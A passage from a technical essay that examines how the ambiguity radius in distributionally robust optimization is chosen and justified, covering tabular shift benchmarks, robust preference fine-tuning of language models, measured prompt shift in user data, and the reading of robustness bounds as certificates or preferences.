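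- the training distribution is known exactly, as if the data were unlimited,
- the loss is a standard classification loss, such as logistic, hinge or cross-entropy, and
- the function f that defines the divergence is differentiable.

Under these conditions, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution. Any other solution agrees with that classifier wherever the worst-case distribution has weight.

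Suppose 70% of the patients with a certain record are sick. If the DRO model classified all patients with that record as healthy, the sick ones would have the higher loss, and the adversary would give them more weight. The sick majority would then be even larger, and classifying these patients as sick would lower the loss. So the model has to classify them as sick, as an ordinarily trained model would. DRO may still lower the predicted probability of disease, say from 70% to 60%, but this matters only if the hospital acts on the probability rather than just the yes-or-no prediction.

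Large neural networks come close to meeting the first condition, but nobody has unlimited data. Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for binary classification with finite data and any differentiable model. They show that a solution found by DRO is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For models that aren't convex, "solution" here means a point where the gradient is zero. A model with limited flexibility may therefore give different answers under DRO. But the steeper loss also makes the model more sensitive to outliers, and in general the model still tends towards the best classifier for the training distribution.

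They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of each dataset. DRO had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight, although on one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the error was 11.5% for DRO and 10.0% for ordinary training. By their first theorem, a classifier with more errors can't have a lower worst-case error over the ball, so DRO also failed to reduce the worst-case error when error is measured by counting mistakes.

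This argument applies only to classification. In regression, people usually train and evaluate a model with the same loss, and a steeper loss can make the model more robust, although outliers remain a problem.

### Evidence from natural shifts

We can't determine from theory how DRO performs on the shifts that actually happen. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from sources such as hospital records and national surveys. In each task, the test population differs from the training population in a known way, such as type of insurance or region of the country. They compared 19 methods, giving each 100 tuning trials and choosing settings by validation accuracy on the training population.

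DRO with chi-square and CVaR sets can be compared directly with the same kind of neural network trained in the ordinary way. After the shift, the two were within one percentage point of each other on ten of the 15 tasks. These are the other five:

| Task | Ordinary network | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| College completion | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Hospital readmission | 61.2% | 57.8% |
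| Home-equity loan repayment | 53.8% | 43.1% |
| Hypertension | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The advantage on college completion is probably luck. When Gardner and colleagues trained the ordinary network twice more with different random seeds, it scored 85.9% both times. On loan repayment and hypertension, DRO's accuracy exactly matches that of a model that always predicts the more common training label, which is presumably what DRO did. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method with no protection against shift, beat DRO on all five tasks.

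Four of the ten near-ties also can't be used to judge which network is more robust. On these tests (childhood lead, sepsis, and two about intensive care), both networks did about as well as a rule that always gives the more common answer, so neither had learned anything useful.

DRO's poor results may come partly from how it was tuned. As with the selection rules in DomainBed, choosing settings on the training population favours models that do well before the shift. On loan repayment, DRO was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network before the shift, at 74.5% against 73.4%, so testing only on data from before the shift would have given no warning. Gardner and colleagues also ran DRO only on simple feed-forward networks. They tried a related method, group DRO, with three stronger architectures on five tasks, and found little or no evidence that it reduced the loss of accuracy.

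The loss of accuracy correlated most strongly, at about 0.7, with the change in the share of "yes" labels. In the health insurance task, that share rose from 22% to 64%. It changed in all 15 tasks, so a Wasserstein ball that doesn't allow labels to change would have excluded all of these shifts, whatever its radius.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. In about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations, the main problem was a change in how the label depends on the inputs, like the reversal in the retailer's data. They warn that conclusions from benchmarks where mainly the inputs change may not hold for these shifts.

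This is compatible with the TableShift result. The share of "yes" labels for hypertension can rise because the new population is older, or because people of the same age have hypertension more often. Only the second changes the relation between inputs and label. A divergence ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels can contain either change, while a set that allows only the input distribution to change can contain only the first.

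*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes DRO and several related approaches as ineffective against real tabular shifts. This evidence is a few years old and limited to tabular data, but it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a ball of some radius matches natural shifts.

### A 20% group and an absurd clinic

Instead of choosing a divergence radius, one can specify the smallest group the model has to work for, such as a fifth of the patients. In their simulated clinic, Thams and colleagues kept the share of sick patients fixed and let the adversary pick any 20% of the sick patients and any 20% of the healthy ones, based on who was tested.

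Since 27% of the healthy patients had a test, the adversary can pick a fifth of the healthy patients, all of them tested. It can also pick a fifth of the sick patients, all of them untested. The set therefore includes a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, although no hospital works like this. The model's accuracy at such a clinic is about 16%.

Making the group larger only partly solves the problem. If each group has to be half of the sick or half of the healthy patients, the worst clinic in the set still tests a larger share of its healthy patients (54%) than of its sick ones (46%).

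Thams and colleagues propose describing the change itself instead. In their clinic example, the log-odds of getting a test are −1 for a healthy patient and 1 for a sick one. They add δ₀ to every patient's log-odds and a further δ₁ for sick patients. Everything else stays the same, including the distribution of lab results among sick and among healthy patients. The user then finds the worst testing policy within some limits on δ₀ and δ₁, shows it to people who know the clinic, and tightens the limits if those people find it unrealistic.

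| Limits on the change | Worst policy allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, and testing falls by at most 20 points | Test fewer patients in both groups | 69% |

Doctors can judge whether a policy is realistic much more easily than whether ρ should be 0.2 or 2. But people may keep tightening the limits until they like the answer. For example, setting δ₁ to zero rules out a clinic becoming worse at telling who needs a test, which could easily happen if it hired less experienced doctors. Thams and colleagues warn that a set which omits important real changes gives false confidence.

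Users must still choose how large a shift to allow, as their larger experiment shows. They generated photos of faces with attributes such as glasses or baldness, and let 31 parameters governing those attributes change. When they limited the overall length of the parameter change to 2, the worst shift they found lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Raising the limit to 8 increased the average drop from about 4 points to 23. In the example they examined closely, the shift they found did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same length, so distance is a poor guide to harm even among shifts of a realistic form.

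### Changing the shape of the set

Supporters of DRO can accept most of this and still defend worst-case training by arguing that the objection applies only to plain balls. A user who knows something about what will change can restrict the ambiguity set to changes of that kind.

| What may change | What the user has to know in advance | What is left to choose |
|---|---|---|
| How common different inputs are | The label depends on the inputs as before | A radius or smallest group |
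| How common each label is | Cases with the same label look as before | A radius |
| The sizes of named groups | The groups, and that each stays the same inside | A radius, unless any mix is allowed |
| A named process, such as testing | Which process changes, and in what form | Limits on the parameters |
| Whatever a generative model can produce | The model can produce the relevant shifts | A limit on the model's loss |
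| Positions of data points, region by region | The regions | One radius per region |

The assumption in the first row often fails. In the clinic, 27% of untested patients are sick. If the clinic stops testing, that share rises to 50%, although the patients' records look the same as before. A set limited to changes in the inputs excludes this shift at any radius. Liu and colleagues found such changes often, so a user needs a specific reason to think that the relation between inputs and labels will stay the same.

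*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) puts a KL ball around the label frequencies only. It gives the example of an ImageNet classifier with an average error of about 24%, but as much as 80% on some classes, so accuracy can fall a lot if those classes become more common. The paper's method did better than several alternatives on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 under adversarial changes to the label frequencies, which is the kind of shift it trains for. TableShift is a harder test because other things change along with the labels. The two methods tested there that guard against label shift did not close the gaps between accuracy before and after the shift, and often lowered both.

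Hu and colleagues recommend named groups as the way round their own negative result. The user sorts the training data by class, time or place, and the adversary may change only the sizes of the groups. For chi-square and a small radius, the worst-case error is then

average error + √ρ × (standard deviation of the error across groups).

If the earlier classifier with 5% error has an error rate of 2% in one half of the population and 8% in the other, its worst-case error at ρ = 1 is 8%, compared with 26.8% for the unrestricted ball. Under the restricted set, two classifiers with the same average error can have different worst-case errors, so training against this set can change which one is best.

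In their experiments with classes as groups, this lowered the worst-case error on the "adult" income dataset from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On satellite images it did no better than ordinary training. They used a radius of 0.5 for both training and evaluation, and suggest that users choose theirs by weighing average error against the spread between groups. Using groups makes the radius easier to interpret, but the user still has to choose it.

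### Sets from generative models and local budgets

The sets described so far that are defined by frequencies or groups only reweight existing cases. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, want a set that also includes new cases, but only realistic ones. They train a generative model, such as a diffusion model, on the data, then let the adversary change the model's parameters to produce harder examples. The model's reconstruction loss on the original data, which measures how well it can still reproduce them, may not exceed ε.

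Wen and Yang prove that, up to terms that don't depend on the model's parameters, this also limits the Burg divergence, which allows new outcomes. If the new distribution gives 1% of its weight to new outcomes and keeps the old ones in their old proportions, the Burg divergence is only about 0.01. It has the opposite limitation to KL, because it becomes infinite if an outcome in the training data stops occurring.

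They report better results than other DRO methods based on generative models, in tests on forecasting and image classification. But ε is still a radius, now in the less familiar units of reconstruction loss, and one of the extra terms in the bound depends on the entropy of the data, so a value that works for one dataset may not suit another. The model also has to be able to produce the shift that occurs. A diffusion model trained on scans from one machine will probably generate new scans that look like they came from that machine.

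Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the Wasserstein ball instead. They object that it has one budget for the whole space, so the adversary can use all of it in one region. Suppose half of a firm's customers are in the city and half in the country, and ε is 1 kilometre. The adversary can leave the city customers where they are and move every country customer by 2 kilometres. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the space into regions beforehand and give each its own budget. If each region gets half the total budget, the average move can't exceed 1 kilometre in either.

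The firm now has two radii to choose instead of one. Papagoudis and Boskos set theirs by simulation, so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen frequency across a given class of distributions. They leave a finite-sample guarantee for later work. In their simulations, these sets could lead to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls. Their main argument for splitting the budget concerns sampling error, which tends to be spread fairly evenly over the space when the data are. A real shift may well be concentrated in one region, for example if a new road changes demand only in the countryside. Local budgets help with such a shift only if the user knows which region should get the larger budget. Diagnostic-transport DRO has a similar limit, since it reshapes the ball using a forecasting model's past errors.

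Most of these sets would have been unlikely to contain the shift caused by the retailer's campaign. A set limited to changes in the inputs rules out the reversed effect of discounts, and one limited to changes in the labels can only change the overall share of customers who leave. Grouping customers by month of first purchase would not have helped, because every month in the training data came before the campaign. A generative model trained on the same customers would have had no example of a discount above 20%. The best candidate is a set that lets the effect of discounts on churn change, including its sign. To choose it, the company would have had to suspect that customers might respond differently to a much larger offer and guess how differently.

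## Whether any radius describes the deployment of general-purpose language models

The retailer's model made one kind of prediction about one company's customers, and the company would still have struggled to choose an ambiguity set that contained the shift its own campaign caused. People all over the world use general-purpose language models for tasks as different as debugging and writing bedtime stories, and they keep finding new uses for them. Researchers have nevertheless started to fine-tune such models with DRO, so they have had to choose radii.

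### Radii in robust fine-tuning

Most of this work concerns the stage of training in which a model learns from choices between two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write replies that score highly without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one. Its loss on one comparison is

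log(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is a constant β times the difference between two changes since the start of training: the change in the log-probability of the preferred reply and the change in that of the rejected one.

The data distribution is therefore a distribution over comparisons, each with a prompt, two replies and a choice between them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts either a Wasserstein ball or a KL ball around it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses a total-variation ball for both RLHF and DPO, so ρ is the share of weight the adversary may move between comparisons. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) introduces a version with separate radii for the prompts, the preferences and the mix of groups in the data. Earlier,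 *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argued that DPO is already a form of DRO and added a second KL ball in a method called Dr. DPO.

| Method | Ambiguity set | Values used | How chosen | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein DPO | Ball around the comparisons | ρ = 0.005 or 0.01 | Design choice | Changed preferences, public benchmarks |
| KL DPO | Ball around the comparisons | Temperature τ from 0.005 to 0.1 | Design choice | The same |
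| Total-variation RLHF and DPO | Ball around the comparisons | ρ from 0.1 to 1.0 | Results on the shifted benchmarks | Benchmarks from other sources |
| Dr. DPO | KL ball around the comparisons | β′ = 1 by default | Trial runs | Reversed labels |
| TPO | Separate balls for groups, prompts and preferences | Up to 0.2, 0.01 and 0.2 | Grid search on unshifted data | Simulated changes of each kind |

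None of these radii comes from data on how prompts or preferences change once a model is in use.

It is also hard to tell how large a shift these values represent. In the Wasserstein version, Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by adding to the DPO loss a penalty equal to the radius ρ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The theorem behind this penalty covers radii that shrink like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Such radii suit sampling error, but the method's stated aim is to protect against a shift in preferences.

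In the KL version, each comparison gets a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), and τ and the spread of the losses determine the radius. Suppose the losses are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then τ = 0.1 corresponds to a KL radius of 0.05²/(2 × 0.1²), or 0.125. At τ = 0.005 the formula gives 50, although no reweighting of 10,000 comparisons can have a KL divergence above 9.2. Nearly all the weight would go to the few comparisons with the highest losses. The spread of the losses also changes during training, so a fixed τ corresponds to a different radius at each stage.

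Xu and colleagues trained a small model on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text and tested it on preferences that shifted towards angry text. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. On public benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the KL version at τ = 0.01 scored 75% on instruction following and 22% on maths, compared with 62% and 3% for ordinary DPO, but it did worse on multi-step reasoning (36% against 44%). Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, because ordinary DPO scored 75% on instruction following and 20% on maths when Jian and Yang trained the same base model on other data.

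### The best radius depends on the algorithm

In Mandal and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, the best value of ρ for a given benchmark differed between training algorithms. If ρ measured how far the benchmark lies from the training data, the best value would be about the same for all of them. PPO in the table is the reinforcement learning algorithm they use for RLHF.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Best ρ |
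|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | RewardBench | 72.3% | 72.9% | 0.2 |
| PPO | HHH Alignment | 66.9% | 68.1% | 0.1 |
| PPO | MT-Bench | 59.9% | 61.6% | 0.1 |
| DPO | HHH Alignment | 69.2% | 70.6% | 0.8 |
| DPO | MT-Bench | 61.1% | 64.4% | 0.4 |

On HHH Alignment, the best ρ was 0.1 for PPO and 0.8 for DPO. At 0.8, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell to 54%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. So ρ seems to act here as a setting of the algorithm, much like a learning rate. Some of the gains are also small, such as the reward model's 0.6-point improvement, which is about the size of its standard error.

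Mandal and colleagues found these values by comparing results on the shifted benchmarks, a method DomainBed calls oracle selection. A user with only held-out data from the training source would have chosen ρ = 1.0 for DPO, because it gave the highest accuracy on that source. On HHH Alignment, that model scored 64.5%, almost five points below ordinary DPO.

Jian and Yang avoided oracle selection by choosing their radii for average accuracy on validation data with no shift. They then tested the models on simulated shifts in short texts about emotions. For one test they sorted the examples into six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data but a sixth each of the test data. This shift moves 32% of the weight from the two largest groups to the other four. The largest group radius in their grid was 0.2, so none of the candidate sets contained the shift. TPO still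 did better than ordinary DPO on this test, at 84.6% against 81.8% for one model and 89.1% against 88.2% for another. Robust training can evidently help even when its radius doesn't describe the shift, but in that case the improvement isn't evidence that the radius was right.

The preference radius in TPO has the clearest meaning. A value of 0.1 lets the adversary reverse the choice in up to 10% of cases. The robust loss for one comparison is then

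log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1 × max(m, 0),

which is lowest at m = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At this margin the model is 90% confident in the preferred reply, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing the margin up. A developer could get a rough idea of this radius by asking several people to judge the same replies. Jian and Yang leave a principled rule for choosing all three radii to future work.

### A radius around the model instead of its users

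Wu and colleagues use the word "radius" for something else. In RLHF, the coefficient β is the price of moving away from the starting model. They show that paying this price amounts to maximizing the reward within a KL ball of radius η around the starting model, where

β = √(V/(2η))

and V is the variance of the reward. Halving β therefore quadruples η. But this ball contains the ways in which the model might learn to reply, and training looks for the best of them instead of the worst. η limits how far the model moves during training and has no direct connection with how far its users' requests move afterwards.

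Dr. DPO puts a ball around the training comparisons, but it reweights them in the opposite direction from the usual DRO adversary. To protect the model from wrong labels, Wu and colleagues give more weight to comparisons the model already fits, which is how robust statistics deals with contamination. In their example, a correct comparison has a loss of 0.1 and a reversed one has a loss of 1.0. With β′ at 0.1, the weights change from 1 and 1 to about 2 and 0. At the default of 1, they are about 1.4 and 0.6. When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a set of dialogues, Dr. DPO raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.8%. The experiment did not change who used the model or what they asked.

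### A measurement with real prompts

To set a radius from evidence, a developer would need to know how much real prompts change and how much the change hurts performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) describe their study as the first to examine both for deployed language models. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They took the first prompt and its reply from each of 479,000 English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024.

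They divided these by time, user group and region. They grouped users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. The nine regions include California, Moscow and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairs, each with a training population and a deployment population.

For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on the training population and the other on data that matched the deployment population. Both answered 100 prompts from the deployment population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. With 27 training sets and three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained 81 models on shifted data.

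They measured the difference between two sets of prompts mainly with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 for sets that look alike and close to 0 for sets with little in common.

| Difference between training and deployment | MAUVE | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
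| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

User groups differ slightly less than time periods by MAUVE score, yet a model trained on the wrong user group lost twice as often as one trained on the wrong time period. Regions differ far more than user groups by this score, but training on the wrong region did about as much harm. The net loss (losses minus wins) was 7 points for time periods. If it grew in proportion to the drop in MAUVE from its random-split value, it would be about 6 points for user groups and 16 for regions, but it was 85 and 87.

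This makes it hard to choose a single radius. Going by these averages, a ball large enough for the drift over time would also contain a switch to another user group, so its worst case would be much too pessimistic about the effect of time alone. A radius tuned instead to the losses that drift causes would be much too small for a launch to new users.

### How much weight the loss rates can bear

The comparison between time and the other two differences isn't entirely fair, because the training sets for different times overlap. A model trained on data up to month 10 and a matched model trained on data up to month 11 draw mostly on the same months, which pushes the result towards a tie. Even the matched model for the last month gets only about a twelfth of its data from that month. For user groups and regions, the matched model trains entirely on the right population, while the other model doesn't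 train on it at all. The loss rate for time would probably have been higher if its splits had been equally strict.

The losses for user groups and regions may also be inflated. A win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low when both models start from the same base and differ only in one training pass over 5,000 to 10,000 examples. One possible reason is that the matched model trained on other prompts from the same people. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often repeat a template, so some test prompts may have closely resembled its training data. Better replies in some groups' data can't explain the gap, because every group is used for both training and deployment, so the advantage would help in one role and hurt in the other.

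The judge may also prefer one of two good answers, so a model that loses 88% of its comparisons could still be useful to nearly everyone. The models were considerably smaller than the ones that wrote WildChat's replies, and the prompts date from a period when people mostly used chatbots for single questions, so the same percentages may not apply to a large model in 2026. The lack of a stable relation between distance and harm is more likely to apply, since the simulated clinic showed it too, in a much simpler setting.

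One also cannot convert a MAUVE score into a radius. The method clusters prompts by their embeddings (the model's numerical representations of the texts), then computes the KL divergence of each population from mixtures of the two. A mixture gives some weight to everything in either population, so these divergences are always finite. Suppose 1% of the new prompts are of a kind that never appeared before and the rest are distributed as before. The KL divergence of the new prompts from the old ones is infinite, but their divergence from an equal mixture of old and new is only 0.002. The score also ignores the distances between clusters, so it doesn't give a Wasserstein distance either.

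### The case that no radius fits

Better measurements might not be enough, because the deployment of a general-purpose model may not have a fixed distance from the training data. People find new tasks for these models, and developers connect them to new tools. Seegmiller and Preum give an example from month 9 of their data, in which a user asks for detailed instructions to feed into Midjourney, an image generator. If the training data has no such requests, a KL or chi-square ball around it can't contain any distribution that includes them, however large the radius.

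A Wasserstein ball can describe deployment, but only with a distance between texts, and there is no agreed one. Jian and Yang use the distance between embeddings, and acknowledge that perturbing embeddings may miss some real changes in prompts. Mandal and colleagues would like to see distances designed for text. Such a distance would also have to reflect how much harm a mistake could do. "List the files I can delete" and "delete the files I list" use almost the same words, but a mistake on the second can do much more harm.

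Users also adapt to the model. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format. They suggest that people had learned what the models could do, though some of the change could have come from different people joining.

This undermines the DRO problem itself, which assumes that the ambiguity set doesn't depend on θ. Suppose a coding assistant fails on 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. Its overall failure rate is 8.5%. Robust training halves the failure rate on hard tasks, which would lower the overall rate to 6.5% if the requests stayed the same. But suppose users notice the improvement and start sending hard tasks half the time. The overall failure rate is then 12.5%, though the users may well be better off, since they get more hard tasks done.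 The new task mix has a chi-square divergence of 1.8 from the old one. The new model caused this shift, so it could not have appeared in logs of the old model's traffic.

Long agent runs make the dependence stronger, because an agent that works for hundreds of steps creates much of its own input. A file it changes at step 10 may be what it reads at step 50. Xu and colleagues distinguish shifts that come from outside, such as changing preferences, from those that arise when a trained model behaves differently from the model that produced its training data. None of the four fine-tuning papers tests a model on long agent runs, and Jian and Yang explicitly keep the pairs of replies fixed in their ambiguity set.

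Small differences add up over a long run, because the KL divergence for the whole run is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If what the agent sees diverges from training conditions by an average of 0.01 per step, a run of 300 steps has a divergence of 3. Suppose 5% of runs fail under training conditions. A distribution in which every run fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05), which is also about 3, so a ball large enough for this shift gives no guarantee about the failure rate. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes may do far better than the worst case, but the radius doesn't measure that ability.

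### The case for a temporary or narrow radius

An operator can keep re-estimating the radius from incoming prompts, so arguably no radius has to last forever. In WildChat, both the drift and the loss rate grew with the time between training and use. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7 and won 30%, while the average was 44% lost and 37% won. A radius meant to last one month can therefore be smaller than one meant to last a year.

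Frequent updates also help with users who adapt. The operator can release a new model to a small share of users, wait until their requests settle, and measure the change before releasing the model to everyone else. This trial will not show what happens when a different group of people arrives. Judging by the figures for user groups, comparing prompts would probably not give enough warning, so the operator would also have to grade replies to the new group.

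A different defence is that few requests are new to a model pretrained on a large part of the internet. Seegmiller and Preum found some support for this using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Shifted prompts differed in perplexity from the training prompts only slightly more than prompts in a random split did, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining is the reason. If so, much of the apparent novelty is a change in how often familiar kinds of request appear, which a divergence ball can describe.

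But the matched models still won more often, so familiarity with a prompt was evidently not enough to produce the answer the judge preferred. Centring the ball on the pretraining data would also require a very large radius. If one company's requests resemble one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents, their KL divergence from the pretraining data is log 10,000, or 9.2. A ball of that radius contains every other slice of the same size, including the one on which the model does worst.

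The defence works best for narrow deployments. Seegmiller and Preum expect shift to be a particular problem for small models with dedicated users, such as those in customer service or medicine, because new users can change the mix of requests. In these deployments, an operator can also list most kinds of request in advance, and so measure the shift across a few dozen categories instead of the space of all texts. Two years of monthly logs give 23 month-to-month changes. A conformal radius needs at least 19 for 95% confidence, provided that the next change is exchangeable with the past ones. A bank could reasonably set a radius for its customer-service assistant this way and revise it whenever the bank launches a new product. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list.

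## What a robustness claim says when the radius is arbitrary

A developer without such a list can still pick a radius by hand and publish the resulting worst-case loss, which may be correct. A DRO guarantee bounds the expected loss by L if the deployment distribution lies within ρ of the nominal one. The proof establishes this bound but gives no reason to think the condition holds.

An arbitrary radius therefore doesn't make the guarantee false, but it leaves no support for the condition that the shift stays within ρ. For the classifier with 5% error, a vendor can correctly quote a worst-case error of 7.2% instead of 26.8% by choosing a chi-square radius of 0.01 instead of 1. A buyer needs to know how likely the condition is to hold. If the shift stays within ρ with probability 90%, the expected loss is at most L with probability at least 90%. Without a probability for the shift, the guarantee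 doesn't give a probability that the expected loss is at most L.

### When failures are rare

The choice of radius matters most for rare failures, which are often the ones people want a guarantee about. Suppose a system fails once in a million test runs, and its developer picks a radius of 0.01. For the classifier with 5% error, a chi-square radius of 0.01 raised the error by less than half. For a failure rate p of one in a million, the same formula gives

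p + √(0.01 × p) ≈ 0.0001,

which is a hundred times the observed rate. With KL divergence, the worst-case rate q solves

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.01,

so q is about 0.0016. Total variation lets the adversary move 1% of the weight onto failures, so the worst-case rate is about 0.01.

| Observed failure rate | Chi-square, ρ = 0.01 | KL, ρ = 0.01 | Total variation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
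| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00033 | 0.0023 | 0.0100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00010 | 0.0016 | 0.0100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00003 | 0.0012 | 0.0100 |

Making the system ten times safer cuts the chi-square bound by about two thirds and the KL bound by about a quarter, but hardly changes the total-variation bound. Switching from chi-square to total variation at the same radius multiplies the bound by a hundred. The published figure therefore depends almost entirely on the developer's choice of distance and radius rather than on the test results.

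A radius of 0.01 is also far larger than it looks here, because doubling the failure rate would give a chi-square divergence of only 0.000001.

Testing less can even improve the guarantee. With 10,000 test runs instead of a million, the developer would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. A chi-square or KL ball contains only reweightings of the observed runs, so if none of them failed, the worst-case failure rate would be zero at every radius.

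### Certificate, sensitivity analysis or regularizer

Whether an arbitrary radius is a problem depends on what the robustness result is for. The result can serve as a certificate, a sensitivity analysis, a regularizer or an expression of preference, and each use needs different evidence.

Using a certificate to bound the loss in deployment requires evidence that the shift is within ρ. An engineer may know the largest change a new sensor can make to a reading, or a bank may have data on enough comparable past shifts to calibrate a radius. The bound may also have to allow for sampling error. If the radius covers the shift with 95% confidence and the allowance for sampling error holds with 95% confidence, the bound on deployment loss holds with at least 90% confidence.

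In a sensitivity analysis, an author shows how the worst-case loss rises with the radius, without claiming that any particular shift will happen. This requires the whole curve, because the ranking of two models can change with the radius, as it did for models A and B at a chi-square radius of 0.01. If the author reports only the results at 0.02, the choice of radius determines which model looks better.

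If DRO is only a regularizer, the radius doesn't have to describe any real shift, and the author needs to show only that the trained model does better on new data. TPO's gain over ordinary DPO under a shift outside all its candidate sets is a good reason to use it. But an author who tuned ρ for accuracy can't justify presenting the worst-case loss at that ρ as protection in deployment, because the tuning didn't measure how far the deployment data will be from the training data.

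### The radius as a preference

Under one interpretation from economics, the radius needs no evidence. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2024) connect DRO to this literature and cite Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, and every ball is red or green. The first urn has 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the second. Most people would rather bet on a draw from the first.

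Suppose the prize is $100 and people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and green would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. But the choice makes sense for someone who considers every share of red balls from 40% to 60% and values each bet by its worst case. A bet on the second urn is then worth $40 for either colour, and a bet on the first is worth $50.

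In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a short list of axioms leads to this behaviour. Most are conventional, for example that preferences are consistent and that an option which is better in every state is better overall. Two do the main work:

- Uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much. Half a bet on red plus half a bet on green pays $50 for certain, which beats $40.
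- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure outcome does not change which of them is better.

Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if they maximized the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, which need not be based on data. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their choices determine the set uniquely.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give a more general version, in which the decision maker ranks options by

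min over p of {E_p[utility] + c(p)}.

The function c assigns a penalty to each distribution p. If the penalty is zero inside a ball and infinite outside it, the result is DRO with a radius. If the penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, the result is the rule that Hansen and Sargent use in macroeconomics, and the coefficient on the divergence takes the place of the radius.

On this reading, a radius cannot be wrong in the way an estimate can. A cautious investor has not made an error if the worst case never happens, just as a homeowner has not made an error by insuring against a fire that never comes. The preference can also be inferred from a person's observed choices, as Strzalecki shows for the parameter of Hansen and Sargent's rule. In the urn example, someone who would pay at most $40 for either bet on the second urn reveals a range of 40% to 60%, if they care only about the average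 payoff under each distribution.

It helps to express the radius in terms the user has preferences about. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, observe that a manager would struggle to relate a KL radius of 0.01 to sales or portfolio returns. They translate it into a limit on the probability of a large loss. In their illustration, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to requiring at most a 2% probability that the portfolio's return falls below −13%. Under the square-root approximation, the same radius subtracts about 0.14 standard deviations from the expected return, so an investor whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5% can ask whether the protection is worth 0.7 percentage points a month.

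I would not let this reading excuse every arbitrary radius, however.

 

One limit of treating the radius as a preference is that the worst-case loss becomes a valuation, which applies only to the person who holds that preference. A hospital that dislikes ambiguity may treat a model with 5% test error as if its error were 11.9%, but the hospital's caution is not evidence that the error will stay below 11.9%, and a regulator or a patient may be more cautious still. The size of the set is also not purely a matter of taste because, as Bariletto and colleagues note, it reflects how little the decision maker knows as well as how much they dislike not knowing.

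The right amount of caution depends on the decision-maker's goal, and a radius picked by hand can also miss that amount. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, treat each level of robustness as a rule for turning data into decisions, and compare the rules before any data arrive. In their simplest example, a player draws 50 balls from an urn, guesses the share of black ones, and loses the square of the error. The player can guess the share in the sample or, more cautiously, move the guess towards one half. By their formulas, the guess should give the sample share a weight of about 88%, with the rest on one half, if the player wants the best result in the least favourable urn, and about 96% if the player cares equally about all possible shares.

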